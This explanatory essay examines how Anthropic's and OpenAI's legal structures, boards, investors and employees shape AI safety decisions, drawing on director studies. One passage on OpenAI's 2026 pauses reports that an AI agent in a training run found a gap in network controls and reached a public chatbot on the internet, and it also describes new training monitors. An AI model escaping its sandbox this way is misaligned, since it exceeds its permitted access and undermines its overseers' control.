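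On the day the shares began trading, Amodei promised that Anthropic would pace the training and release of its systems, "taking as long as is necessary" to be confident that they were safe and under human control, and would not give in to business or political pressure. Taken literally, this promise restores much of what the company gave up in February, because it makes no exception for what rivals do. But a speech does not bind the board. A shareholder might cite it in a suit for misleading investors if evidence showed that Amodei had approved a release without that confidence, though judges often dismiss such statements as too general for investors to rely on.

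### Investors' response

Investors accepted a board that may put the public first and founders they cannot outvote. Anthropic raised a record $81.3 billion in the public offering and another $26 billion in a private sale, and the market valued it at more than $1 trillion. Founder control has become common. Of the 31 technology companies that went public in the United States in 2025, 15 had more than one class of stock. According to data that Lichtenberg cites, technology companies that have gone public with such structures since 1980 outperformed comparable stocks by about 19 percentage points in their first three years. But founders of the most promising companies can insist on keeping control, so the structure may not have caused the higher returns.

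The sale doesn't show whether buyers welcomed Anthropic's concern for safety as good for business or expected it to cost them very little. No shareholder is known to have sued or publicly challenged the company over its safety policy since trading began, but two weeks is too short to learn how investors would treat an expensive delay.

If one came, Tallarita expects the share price to react and investors to put pressure on the company, even though they lack the votes to change its course. Investors could apply that pressure by refusing to provide more money. Mowshowitz puts Anthropic's commitments to buy computing power at roughly $800 billion, against $131 billion in hand before the listing. The offering and private sale together raised at most another $107 billion. Anthropic must get the rest from customers, lenders or new shareholders, none of whom has any duty to put humanity first.

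## OpenAI: a duty to humanity, a failed dismissal and a new structure

OpenAI, which develops ChatGPT, once went further than Anthropic in freeing its board from investors. From 2019, a nonprofit controlled the business, its mission came before investors' returns, and those returns were capped. The nonprofit's directors had no duty to maximise profit. In November 2023 they dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, but he returned within four days under pressure from employees and investors.

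### The 2019 design

OpenAI began in 2015 as a Delaware nonprofit, a corporation without shareholders. *The Punctilio of Humanity* (Latsonas, 2026) recounts that OpenAI's certificate of incorporation stated that it was "not organized for the private gain of any person" and irrevocably dedicated its property to safe AI research. Supporters pledged $1 billion in donations. In 2017 Altman told an interviewer that OpenAI never wanted to make decisions for shareholders' benefit.

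Two years later OpenAI announced that it would need billions of dollars for computers and staff, more than it could raise from donors. It set up a for-profit arm that could sell stakes to investors. The arm began as a limited partnership, and by 2024 its main business was a limited liability company (LLC) called OpenAI Global.

An LLC suits a company with a mission because Delaware law lets an LLC's owners decide what its managers owe them. The LLC's agreement can expand, restrict or eliminate fiduciary duties, whereas a corporation cannot abolish the duty of loyalty. OpenAI told investors and employees that its mission "always comes first", even if they lost their whole stake. If its managers had ordered the three-month delay and recorded that it would cost investors $200 million, the investors would have had little to sue over because, unlike eBay at craigslist, they had agreed to those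 terms when they invested.

The nonprofit's board controlled the LLC through intermediate companies. According to Weiss, most of the board's members held no stake in the business, and for at least part of this period only the directors could appoint or remove directors. Microsoft, which had reportedly committed more than $13 billion by 2024, had no vote on the board.

OpenAI capped the first investors' returns at 100 times their investment. Someone who invested $10 million could receive at most $1 billion, and the nonprofit would get anything above that. Later investors reportedly had lower caps and, according to press rumours, the cap on Microsoft's first $1 billion was 20 times.

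### How a cap changes an investor's incentives

The caps were meant to share the wealth if OpenAI succeeded far beyond expectations. They were also meant to give investors and employees less reason to put profit ahead of safety, since they would gain nothing from profits above the cap.

Weiss doubts that caps achieve the second purpose. He returns to the $100 million startup whose safety feature has an even chance of raising its value to $120 million or lowering it to $90 million. He supposes that two people each own half of the company and that only one of them has a cap. The table shows what each owner would receive if somebody bought the company.

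| Owner's cap | Without the feature | If the company is worth $120 million | If the company is worth $90 million | Average with the feature | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $50 million | $60 million | $45 million | $52.5 million | +$2.5 million |
| $500 million | $50 million | $60 million | $45 million | $52.5 million | +$2.5 million |
| $50 million | $50 million | $50 million | $45 million | $47.5 million | −$2.5 million |
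| $5 million | $5 million | $5 million | $5 million | $5 million | None |

An owner with a $50 million cap bears half of any loss but gets none of the gain, which goes to the nonprofit. The nonprofit receives $10 million if the feature succeeds, or $5 million on average. The feature is therefore good for the company as a whole and for the public, but this owner has a financial reason to veto it. A cap of $500 million is too high to make any difference. A cap of $5 million makes the owner financially indifferent to the feature, so even slight concern for the public would lead the owner to support it.

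The same caution makes a capped owner resist reckless gambles. Suppose the startup could release a product early, with an even chance of being worth $150 million or $60 million. An uncapped half-owner would gain $2.5 million on average and might be tempted, while the owner with the $50 million cap would lose $10 million on average and would want to wait. A cap near an investor's expected payout therefore discourages all financial risk, and it helps safety only when the dangerous choice is also the financially riskier one.

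Some investors also profit in ways that a cap doesn't limit. Microsoft, for example, licensed OpenAI's technology for its own products. Weiss cites a survey of 79 corporate venture funds in which only 11% put financial returns ahead of strategic aims such as early access to technology. An investor with strategic aims might press for faster releases even after reaching its cap.

### Altman's dismissal and return

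On 17 November 2023 the nonprofit's board dismissed Altman, saying that he had not been "consistently candid" with it. About 700 of OpenAI's 770 employees then threatened to leave for Microsoft. Altman returned four days later, and most of the directors who had dismissed him left the board.

No court took part in this reversal. Investors could not vote the directors out, and a suit claiming that the board had neglected their profits would have conflicted with the terms they had accepted. But OpenAI depended on investors for money and computing power, and Microsoft was ready to hire OpenAI's staff. Weiss calls this kind of influence informal control, and argues that even directors who care only about the public may give in to it if the company would otherwise fail.

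OpenAI's directors faced that choice. If the staff had moved to Microsoft, they could have continued the same work in an ordinary corporation, and the nonprofit would have controlled a company with hardly anyone in it. A board that wanted only to protect humanity could reasonably have backed down. The episode supports the practical half of the argument about safer AI, that directors will not put safety first. It also shows that this can happen without any legal duty to shareholders.

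How much the dismissal reveals about safety depends on why the board acted, which is still in dispute. Tallarita (2024) attributed the dismissal to safety concerns and its failure to the influence of investors, including Microsoft and the venture firm Thrive Capital. According to Stokel-Walker, an independent review found that the board had acted because of a breakdown in trust, not concern about AI safety. OpenAI announced that conclusion after Altman had returned. Gioino (2026) reports in *Anthropic is about to sell a safety mission Wall Street can veto* that former directors later testified in court that Altman had misled them.

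These accounts overlap, because a board that cannot rely on what its chief executive says cannot check whether a model is safe. But the directors had not delayed or blocked a release, and the employees were objecting to the chief executive's dismissal. They might have reacted much more calmly if the board had ordered three more months of testing.

### The restructuring of 2025

In late 2024 OpenAI raised $6.6 billion. Reuters reported that the money depended on OpenAI changing its structure and removing the profit cap within two years. In December OpenAI proposed to turn the business into a PBC, in which the nonprofit would hold shares instead of having full control.

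The plan could proceed only if the attorneys general of Delaware and California, who supervise charities on the public's behalf, did not object. In April 2025 a group of AI researchers, legal scholars and others, including three Nobel laureates, urged them in an open letter, *Not for Private Gain*, to block it. OpenAI revised the plan in May so that the nonprofit would keep control. In October both attorneys general indicated that they would not object to the new terms, and OpenAI completed the restructuring.

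| | Before the restructuring | December 2024 plan | Since October 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal form of the business | Limited partnership, later an LLC | PBC | PBC, called OpenAI Group |
| Nonprofit's position | Full control | Large shareholder without full control | Appoints and removes every director; owns about 26% |
| Investors' returns | Capped | Caps removed for at least some investors | Ordinary shares, apparently without caps |
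| Directors' duty on safety | Put the mission first | Balance the mission against other interests | Consider only the mission |

Microsoft owns about 27% of OpenAI Group. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, owns slightly less, but it controls the board and can veto major transactions. Employees, former employees and other investors own the remaining 47%.

Harvard legal scholars Fried and Reiter write in *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk*, a summary of their paper, that OpenAI Group's directors balance shareholders' returns against other interests in most decisions, as at any PBC, but must ignore investors' interests on safety and security. This is stricter than the rule at Anthropic, where directors may put the public first but must still weigh what shareholders would lose.

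The stricter rule still doesn't oblige OpenAI Group's directors to delay a model. OpenAI's mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can outperform people at a wide range of tasks, benefits all of humanity. A director could honestly believe that releasing a model now would help patients, or would stop a less careful rival from taking the lead. Directors could also recast commercial arguments as arguments about the mission, since OpenAI needs revenue to pay for it. And somebody has to decide which questions concern safety. Releasing a model with dangerous abilities clearly does, but assigning engineers to a new product rather than to testing is easier to describe as ordinary business.

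The foundation's Safety and Security Committee can require changes to safety procedures and halt a release, even if the model meets OpenAI's own safety thresholds. A memorandum between OpenAI and California's attorney general sets out this power. Ordinarily, though, a staff group assesses the risks and recommends safeguards, and Altman or someone he designates decides whether to release the model. To intervene, the committee has to learn of a problem and choose to overrule that decision.

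Most of the people who would overrule management also help to run the business. When Fried and Reiter wrote, every foundation director except Zico Kolter, who chairs the safety committee, also sat on the board of OpenAI Group. In September 2026 the foundation added Paul Christiano to its board. Christiano, a safety researcher who had been one of Anthropic's first trustees, attends the commercial board's meetings as a non-voting observer.

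Ellen Aprill, a scholar of nonprofit law whom Stokel-Walker interviewed, thinks the settlement protects the mission better than the earlier proposals did. But she said that for directors who sit on both boards, "it's hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits". She added that outsiders cannot easily judge how well OpenAI governs itself because it has to publish so little.

### What the critics objected to

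*Not for Private Gain* warned in April 2025 that the original plan would remove most or all of the safeguards OpenAI itself had called important. The revised plan answered the objection about control, but a second letter in May argued that a PBC's duty to the public is "toothless in practice". The letter pointed out that only shareholders can enforce the duty, and even a shareholder with full control can, by default, only dismiss directors.

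Weiss accepts that these points describe the default rules but replies that companies can write stronger ones. A certificate of incorporation can give a particular shareholder a veto, and Delaware's code now expressly allows companies to grant such rights by contract. The final terms partly followed this approach. A committee that can halt a release has a more useful power than Anthropic's trustees, whose main power is to replace directors.

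The letter writers also objected to the loss of the caps. OpenAI has said that everyone now holds ordinary stock that grows in value with the company, which most readers took to mean that the caps had gone. In November 2025 the letter writers noted that OpenAI had not disclosed the details. Removing the caps has an uncertain effect on safety, as the startup example shows, but a clearer effect on the distribution of wealth. If OpenAI earned returns far above the old caps, the nonprofit would have received everything over them under the old structure, but would now receive about a quarter.

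Enforcing the new terms falls mainly to the attorneys general. OpenAI's Charter still declares that its "primary fiduciary duty is to humanity", but no member of the public can sue over that sentence, and Latsonas finds it hard to see how so broad a duty could bind anyone. Tallarita considers attorneys general too busy and understaffed to police nonprofits. In this case, however, they obtained real concessions, and Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, has said that her office is "not shy to go into the courtroom".

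Jesse Fried told Gioino he would not be surprised to see OpenAI ask the attorneys general to modify the agreement if the structure made it hard to sell shares to the public at a good price. He was less worried about OpenAI dropping the word "safely" from its mission statement, because the attorneys general still require the foundation to focus on safety.

### Musk's lawsuit

Elon Musk, who co-founded OpenAI and gave it money in its early years, sued it in a California state court in 2024. He claimed that a "founding agreement" bound OpenAI to develop AGI for the public's benefit, and he asked the court to hold OpenAI to that purpose and make it return improper profits.

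Tallarita found several weaknesses in Musk's case. It was unclear whether the founding agreement was a contract. Even if it was, it called for work to benefit the public "when applicable", which left the board to decide when that was. Musk also relied on the fiduciary duties of a nonprofit's directors, which usually only an attorney general can enforce. Evidence had also emerged that Musk had once thought OpenAI should be partly for profit.

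Musk withdrew the suit in June 2024 and filed a new one in federal court that August, again alleging that OpenAI had abandoned its commitment to remain a nonprofit. He also tried to block the restructuring. Former employees, represented by the Harvard law professor Lawrence Lessig, filed a brief urging the court to take the constraints of the nonprofit form seriously. On 18 May 2026 a federal jury ruled against Musk.

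He accused OpenAI of pursuing profit too eagerly, whereas cautious directors are supposed to fear the opposite complaint. He also sued over promises to a charity's supporters, so the case has little bearing on what directors owe investors. It does show how hard it is to enforce a social mission from outside. Tallarita concluded that AI companies should give outsiders the legal power and a strong incentive to hold them to their promises, and should disclose as much as listed companies do.

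### Guardians who do too much

Fried and Reiter think that the guardians of the mission in a structure like OpenAI's may do too little to protect it, but may also go too far. Skeptics usually expect them to do too little, because founders, investors and employees with shares all press for growth, while the guardians gain nothing by resisting. But if guardians choose their own successors and have no stake in the company, nobody can easily stop them from harming investors, and they may damage their own cause as well.

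Their main example is the ice cream maker Ben & Jerry's. The consumer goods company Unilever bought it in 2000 and agreed to independent directors who would appoint their own successors and could overrule Unilever to protect the brand's social mission. In July 2021 the directors announced, against Unilever's wishes, that Ben & Jerry's would not renew its Israeli licensee's contract, because they thought sales there conflicted with the brand's values. Customers organised counter-boycotts, and several American states sold their Unilever holdings. Unilever's shares fell 8% in a week and more than a fifth over six months.

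In 2022 Unilever overrode the directors and gave the licensee what it needed to keep selling the ice cream permanently in Israel and the territories it controls. The directors' attempt to end those sales had therefore made them permanent. Fried and Reiter think the OpenAI board's action backfired in the same way. In their account, the board nearly wiped out the investors, Altman stayed, and researchers including Ilya Sutskever and Mira Murati eventually left to start competing companies. OpenAI may have become less safe as a result.

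The comparison covers only three companies, including Anthropic, and has other weaknesses. Unilever sells many other products, so a dispute over ice cream may explain only part of the fall in its shares. Both sets of guardians also lost. If Unilever could override its independent directors and OpenAI's staff could force out its directors, the guardians may have had too little real power, which is closer to Tallarita's reading of the events of 2023. The claim that OpenAI's board defeated its own purpose assumes that this purpose was safety, which the independent review contradicts. It also assumes that OpenAI would have been safer if the board had done nothing, which nobody can test.

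Harm to investors is a weaker objection at OpenAI than at Unilever, because OpenAI's investors had accepted that they might lose their whole investment for the sake of the mission. The important question for the public is whether guardians make AI safer.

Fried and Reiter recommend letting a large majority of investors remove the guardians, as Anthropic did before it changed the rule for its listing. Fried expects guardians who know this to "back off" when investors strongly object. That would prevent another crisis like the one in 2023, but it would weaken the guardians when safety is most expensive.

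A narrower power, such as letting a committee hold back one model for a stated period, may work better than either arrangement. In 2023, OpenAI's board could act only by confronting the whole company over its leader. Such a delay gives employees much less reason to leave, and the committee can reverse it without anybody losing their job.

### The pauses of 2026

OpenAI stopped some of its most advanced work twice in 2026. The first pause followed a cyberattack on the AI startup Hugging Face that involved OpenAI's AI. OpenAI also had early evidence that its next model, Astra, might be good enough at hacking to reach the highest risk level in its safety policy. OpenAI disclosed in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, that it had paused reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and error, for two weeks on the models it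 planned to release next.

Smaller training runs continued during the pause, while the largest planned run stayed on hold after the two weeks had ended. OpenAI wrote that the new security work had "incurred great cost and delays to frontier research". It also introduced monitoring that adds roughly 20% to the computing cost of the work it covers. OpenAI will not bill customers for this, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*. Staff must pause the monitored work if they cannot dismiss an alarm within 30 minutes.

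On 20 September an AI agent in a training run found a gap in OpenAI's network controls and reached a public chatbot on the live internet. OpenAI stopped that run. IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026) reports that the company then paused all other training and evaluation of its most capable models, and any work in which those models used tools. The pause ended on 1 October, according to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*. Condon's *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (2026) reports that OpenAI expects to have to "hit pause" again.

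In both pauses, OpenAI accepted delay for the sake of safety. But the board of an ordinary corporation could have defended both as good for business, so they don't show that OpenAI needed its unusual duties to make these decisions. OpenAI's August announcement describes the first pause as the company's own decision and does not mention the foundation's safety committee. The committee's power to halt a release against management's wishes has not been publicly tested.

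No investor appears to have challenged either pause in court or in public. OpenAI's investors would have had a poor case, since its directors must disregard investors' interests on safety issues. Investors also had other ways to respond. *SoftBank slides as it borrows $11.87bn more for OpenAI* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that shares in SoftBank, a large investor in OpenAI, fell by as much as 13% on 14 September as industry leaders called for a slowdown. The fall came before the September pause, and banks still lent SoftBank more than the $10 billion it had sought for its OpenAI investment.

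In late October some investors reduced their commitments to OpenAI's next funding round, and the target fell from about $30 billion to $20 billion. *OpenAI funding round target cut to $20bn as investors pull back* (Dina, 2026) links this to a general fall in AI shares rather than to the pauses. Even so, investors withheld about $10 billion without having to prove a breach of duty.

Shareholders did sue Microsoft's leaders in August, but over what they had told investors. The shareholders allege that executives praised the company's AI products and its partnership with OpenAI while Microsoft broke copyright law and fell behind other developers, according to Law360's *Microsoft Heads Accused Of Lying To Investors On AI Strategy*. A company that paused openly would be much harder to accuse of misleading investors than one that hid a delay.

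On 30 November Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, published OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, which proposes shared safety standards for AI developers. It argues that a company that holds back on its own can lose ground to its rivals, according to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), a summary by the website ai-today.org. OpenAI had some experience of this in August, when it disclosed its first pause and Anthropic said that it did not need to slow down.

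## How directors decide when the law leaves them a choice

A court would almost certainly dismiss a suit over a three-month delay if the board had recorded an honest business reason for it. But some directors may not know this, and others may think they owe shareholders the profit even if no one can sue. Researchers have studied how directors choose between shareholders and other people by asking them to vote on hypothetical cases and by reading the contracts they negotiated when selling their companies.

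### A vote on an unregulated toxin

In *Corporate Directors and Social Responsibility*, the accounting scholar Rose (2007) ran an experiment with 34 serving directors of Fortune 200 companies at a training seminar. On average, they were 57 and had served on six boards. He randomly assigned half to vote as directors of a company listed on the New York Stock Exchange and half to vote as partners in a private partnership.

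In one case, a brief gap in federal rules allowed the owner of some of Oregon's last old-growth forest to sell it for timber. In the other, a plastics factory released two toxins at 50 parts per million. New rules would soon limit Toxin A to 25, but no rule covered Toxin B, although recent university studies had found it just as dangerous. Participants had to decide whether to buy expensive equipment to control Toxin B. In both cases, lawyers, accountants and an independent firm of actuaries had advised that the harmful choice would make more money for the owners, even after allowing for bad publicity.

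| | Voting as directors (17 people) | Voting as partners (17 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Preserve the forest | 1 | 7 |
| Control Toxin B | 2 | 14 |

If the role made no difference, chance would produce a gap as large as Toxin B's in fewer than one in 10,000 experiments. The forest result is weaker than Rose reported. He put the probability of a chance result below 0.1%, but an exact test on his counts gives about 4%.

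Rose then interviewed the participants. All of them recognised the ethical problem, and most of those voting as directors said it upset them. Nearly all of this group explained their votes by citing their legal responsibility to shareholders. One said, "I cannot violate my responsibility to owners". A lawyer in the group thought new rules on board independence made it more important than ever to keep personal wishes out of a decision. Nobody voting as a partner mentioned legal liability.

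Rose concludes that the directors chose the vote that would be easiest to defend in court. If so, they probably overestimated their legal risk, whether or not they were right about what they owed shareholders. A board that honestly doubted the consultants' forecast could have bought the equipment, recorded its doubts and relied on the business judgment rule.

One participant reasoned this way. He voted against the profitable choice in both cases, arguing that the estimates were probably wrong and left out the long-term cost of harming people. He was also the only participant with the title of social responsibility officer, a role he performed on two boards. He felt he owed society at least as much as he owed shareholders.

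The experiment doesn't isolate the effect of the law, because the partners were also spending their own money. A director might think it wrong to be generous with other people's savings even if the law allowed it. Partners also owe one another legal duties and may be personally liable for harm their firm causes. The interviews don't settle the question either, because directors could be citing a legal duty as a respectable excuse for doing what is profitable.

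Some participants may also have wanted to look good. Fourteen of the partners voted to control Toxin B, but only eight thought that most other partners would. The people voting as directors had the same reason to want to look good, yet 15 of the 17 voted to keep releasing the toxin. A better test of whether mistaken beliefs about the law affect votes would make every participant a director and give half of them accurate advice about the business judgment rule before they voted.

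### Swedish directors judge the Ford and Cubs cases

Directors with the same legal duties can still disagree about what to do. Adams, Licht and Sagiv (2011), in *Shareholders and Stakeholders*, sent a questionnaire to the directors and chief executives of all 288 companies listed in Sweden and received answers from 502 board members and 126 chief executives or their deputies.

The questionnaire described dilemmas from real court cases without naming the companies. One came from Henry Ford's dispute with the Dodge brothers and another from the Cubs' refusal to install floodlights. A third came from a British newspaper company that sold its assets and wanted to give its workers and pensioners more than it owed them. Respondents rated how strongly they agreed with a proposal that favoured shareholders and with one that favoured somebody else.

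On average, ordinary directors and chief executives sided with shareholders against employees, consumers and the local community. They did so even in the Cubs dilemma, although the Illinois court had allowed Wrigley to put the neighbourhood first.

Individual answers varied widely, partly with personal values, which Adams and colleagues measured with a standard psychological questionnaire. Directors who cared most about power, achievement and independence tended to favour shareholders, while those who cared most about the welfare of all people and of nature tended to favour them less. These values explained 21% of the variation in how strongly people favoured shareholders.

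A director's role on the board explained another 16%. In most sizeable Swedish companies, trade unions can appoint two or three directors, who owe the company the same legal duties as their colleagues. These union appointees sided with employees against shareholders. They favoured shareholders over consumers and the community, but by a smaller margin than other directors did.

The respondents all worked under the same company law, so the law cannot explain why they disagreed. It may explain why most favoured shareholders, but a survey in one country cannot test that. Licht and Adams (2019), in *Shareholders and Stakeholders Around the World*, later studied more than 900 directors from over fifty countries and reported that personal values and national institutions together guide such decisions. The Swedish results are also correlations. Values form early, so they probably influence a director's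 decisions rather than the reverse, but a career in finance, for example, could attract people with certain values and also teach them to favour shareholders. Only 37% of the board members replied, and those who did may not be typical.

In Rose's experiment, by contrast, personal beliefs about a company's responsibilities predicted how people voted as partners but not how they voted as directors. This may be weak evidence about the influence of values, because so few of the 17 directors dissented that their votes hardly varied. American directors may also consider a wider range of interests than they discuss. Adams and colleagues cite a 1989 survey by Jay Lorsch and Elizabeth MacIver, in which most directors of large American companies felt more accountable to other groups than to shareholders but avoided revealing this in board meetings.

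The Swedish directors favored more generous principles than their votes reflected. When asked which philosophy their company should post on its website, most preferred a promise to serve many groups to a promise to serve shareholders. AI companies' published principles may be an equally poor guide to how their boards would vote on an expensive delay. Dammann (2024), in *Publicly Traded Public Benefit Corporations*, notes that many corporations want to persuade investors, customers and employees that they care about more than profit, and places PBCs at the forefront of this movement. But becoming a PBC changes directors' legal duties as well as the company's public image.

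### What directors asked for when they sold their companies

More than thirty American states, though not Delaware, have passed constituency statutes, which allow directors to consider employees, suppliers, communities and other groups when deciding whether to sell a company. Most of these laws date from the takeover battles of the 1980s and early 1990s. Researchers can use them to test whether directors protect these groups when the law expressly lets them.

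*For Whom Corporate Leaders Bargain* (Bebchuk, Kastiel and Tallarita, 2021) examined 110 sales of public companies in 17 of these states between 2000 and 2019. The buyers were private equity firms, which buy companies largely with borrowed money and try to raise their value. The largest deal was worth $70 billion, but more than half were worth less than $500 million. Employees had good reason to worry about such buyers, because earlier research had found that employment at public companies fell by 13% in the two years after a private equity firm bought them, compared with similar companies.

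The directors bargained hard. Talks with the eventual buyer typically lasted almost six months, and the price improved in 78% of the deals.

| Group | What the sellers obtained |
|---|---|
| Shareholders | A median price 25% above the market price |
| Executives, as a team | A median of $13.1 million for their shares and $8.1 million in other payments |
| Outside directors, as a team | A median of $8.1 million for their shares and $1 million in other payments |
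| Employees | Limits on dismissals in at most five deals; pay and benefits protected in 68% of deals, usually for about a year |
| Local communities | A pledge to keep the headquarters in place in 8% of deals, and to continue local investment or giving in 4% |
| Suppliers, creditors and the environment | Nothing |

Even these promises to employees and communities were weak, because in 94% of the deals the contract expressly barred the intended beneficiaries from enforcing them.

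Bebchuk and colleagues considered whether fear of the law explained the directors' choices. In 58 of the deals, the company came from a state whose courts had expressly rejected the Revlon rule, so its directors didn't have to get shareholders the highest price. They still didn't limit dismissals in 95% of those deals. The need for shareholders' approval didn't explain much either. In 30 deals, the price was more than 25% above the market price and holders of over 70% of the shares voted in favour. The directors in those deals could probably have accepted slightly less money in exchange for protecting workers, but almost none of them did.

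The study attributes this to directors and executives owning shares and gaining nothing from protecting other groups. That is only part of the answer, because protecting those groups would take little from executives. If a board sold a company for $500 million and gave up 1% of the price to help dismissed workers, the workers would receive $5 million. An executive team due $13 million for its shares would lose about $130,000. Perhaps losses of that size were enough to deter directors and executives, but they may also have thought of the money for workers as belonging to the shareholders.

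Some directors may therefore still have acted on a mistaken view of the law. A director who wrongly thought that the Revlon rule applied everywhere would behave the same way in a state that had rejected it, especially if the company's lawyers were used to Delaware deals. The study shows that directors seldom used the freedom the statutes gave them, but not what they believed. It also leaves out companies that were never sold, so a board that used its statute to turn away a harmful buyer would not appear in the data.

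### Are these choices anything like releasing a model?

The toxin case resembles a decision to release an AI model, even though the vote was invented. In both, the product is legal and profitable, it may injure strangers, and no regulator has yet set a limit. The main difference is that Rose told participants what the financial result would be. An AI company's board can only guess what a disaster would cost it, so directors who want to delay can often do so in the honest belief that waiting will pay. Rose's figure of 15 votes out of 17 for the harmful choice is therefore probably too pessimistic for most release decisions. It is a better guide when the company's own forecast clearly shows that waiting would lose shareholders money.

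Directors probably also look worse in the buyouts than they would when deciding whether to release a model. Outside directors kept a seat after the sale in only 16% of the deals, so most would not have to face the workers whose jobs they had failed to protect. Directors who release a dangerous model stay on the board, and an accident could ruin the company and their reputations. That gives them a selfish reason to take precautions that benefit the company, but much less reason to take those that benefit only outsiders.

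In both studies, directors made the decision themselves. At an AI company such as OpenAI, directors may never see release decisions, because management normally approves releases. The Swedish survey suggests this difference may matter less than it seems, because chief executives answered much as ordinary directors did.

AI companies can also choose directors with unusual values. If the Swedish results apply to AI companies, the power to appoint directors may affect safety more than the wording of directors' legal duties. Anthropic's trust can appoint a majority of the company's board. The union-appointed directors and Rose's social responsibility officer suggest that giving one director the job of speaking for the public might also help. But the officer is a single example, and the Swedish directors had the support of unions. People whom an AI system might injure have no such organisation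 to choose a director or replace one who stops listening to them.

OpenAI's board acted on a duty that hardly anyone could have enforced when it dismissed Sam Altman in 2023. The board soon had to reverse the dismissal, but a former director defended it by saying that the nonprofit's mission "comes first".

### Pay, votes, money and rivals

Changing directors' duties would not change how companies pay them. Anthropic's employees hold an average of about $44 million each in a company worth more than $1 trillion. If a delay were expected to cost Anthropic's shareholders $200 million in total, the share borne by an employee with an average holding would be less than $9,000. But if investors took the delay as a sign that Anthropic was falling behind, and the share price dropped by 5%, the same employee would lose $2.2 million on paper. Directors and executives paid in shares may therefore worry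 more about how investors will interpret a delay than about its direct cost.

Shareholders' votes can also force out a careful board. Hart and Zingales, economists who think companies should maximise shareholders' welfare, say this could happen even if most shareholders want the company to behave well. A bidder offers a high price because it plans to drop the company's costly standards. Each small shareholder knows that their own sale won't decide the outcome, so they sell. Directors who expect such a bid may drop the standards first to keep their seats. Hart and Zingales call this process "amoral drift" and add that it can happen without a bidder, because directors think they have a duty to maximise shareholder value. Voting control like that of Anthropic's founders or Mark Zuckerberg blocks the takeover, but directors would stop believing they have this duty only if they understood the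 law accurately.

Investors and suppliers of computing power can also refuse to deal with a company, whatever duties its directors have. Even the July 2026 Delaware ruling on PBC directors' duties arose from a challenge to a financing, according to CLS Blue Sky Blog.

Competition can determine whether a precaution is profitable. In the earlier example, the three-month delay cost the company $400 million and, on the lower estimate of its losses from a disaster, saved it $200 million on average. Suppose that $300 million of the cost is business that rivals would take while the model was on hold. If a law made every developer wait, the company would keep that business and the delay would cost it only $100 million. Shareholders would then gain $100 million on average instead of losing $200 million. Directors with a strict duty to shareholders could therefore support such a law, even though the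 same duty would keep them from delaying alone.

### Employees and suppliers with shares

*Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance*, published in the Harvard Law Review in 2025, argues that Anthropic and OpenAI guarded against the wrong people. Both weakened the influence of ordinary shareholders but gave large stakes to employees and to the technology companies that supplied their computing power. These groups, which the article calls "superstakeholders", want profit as much as any investor does, and they can also cripple the company by withdrawing labor or computing power it cannot replace.

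Young companies are short of cash and banks hesitate to lend to them, so they create superstakeholders by paying scarce engineers and important suppliers partly in shares. Employees who live on a salary and suppliers waiting for their bills to be paid usually prefer a stable company, but those with a large stake may prefer a riskier plan because they stand to gain a fortune if it succeeds.

OpenAI is the article's main example. After the board dismissed Altman, some outside investors withdrew from deals to buy employees' shares and considered writing the company's equity down to zero. The employees who threatened to leave therefore had a lot of money at stake. In February 2024, three months after Altman's return, employees could sell shares at a price that valued OpenAI at $80 billion, up from $29 billion a year earlier. Microsoft also had power over OpenAI through its servers, and Altman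 had once told an interviewer that OpenAI's work would be effectively paralysed if Microsoft cut them off.

The article describes its account of why the employees revolted as speculation. They may have trusted Altman, or distrusted a board that had explained itself badly. Employees also do not always push for profit. Some former OpenAI staff, for example, defended its nonprofit constraints in court.

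Part of the argument has been out of date since Anthropic's listing. The article described ordinary shareholders as a "virtually nonexistent threat" to private AI companies, but Anthropic now has public investors as well as superstakeholders. The listing also makes it easier for employees to sell their shares, and those who sell will have less to lose from a delay. Employees who keep their shares can watch the market's reaction every day.

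The article considers tying employees' pay to safety as one remedy. They would receive more shares after three years if the company met its safety goals and avoided accidents, and fewer if it didn't. But safety is hard to measure, and whoever measured it would have power over everyone's pay. The article prefers that an outside body, such as Anthropic's trust, do the measuring rather than a board that might itself drift towards profit. Three years may also be too short, because a researcher could collect the shares long before a dangerous flaw came to light, but many recruits would reject a much longer wait.

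A company could also borrow from investors who care about safety and use the cash to pay employees and suppliers, so that it can give away fewer shares. It could issue bonds that it need not repay if it meets its safety goals, or low-interest debt that converts into shares if it abandons them. Existing shareholders would then lose money if they pressed the board into cutting corners. It would be hard to find enough lenders willing to accept a poor return for the sake of safety. This kind of borrowing could hardly cover more than a small part of what Anthropic has promised to spend on computing power.
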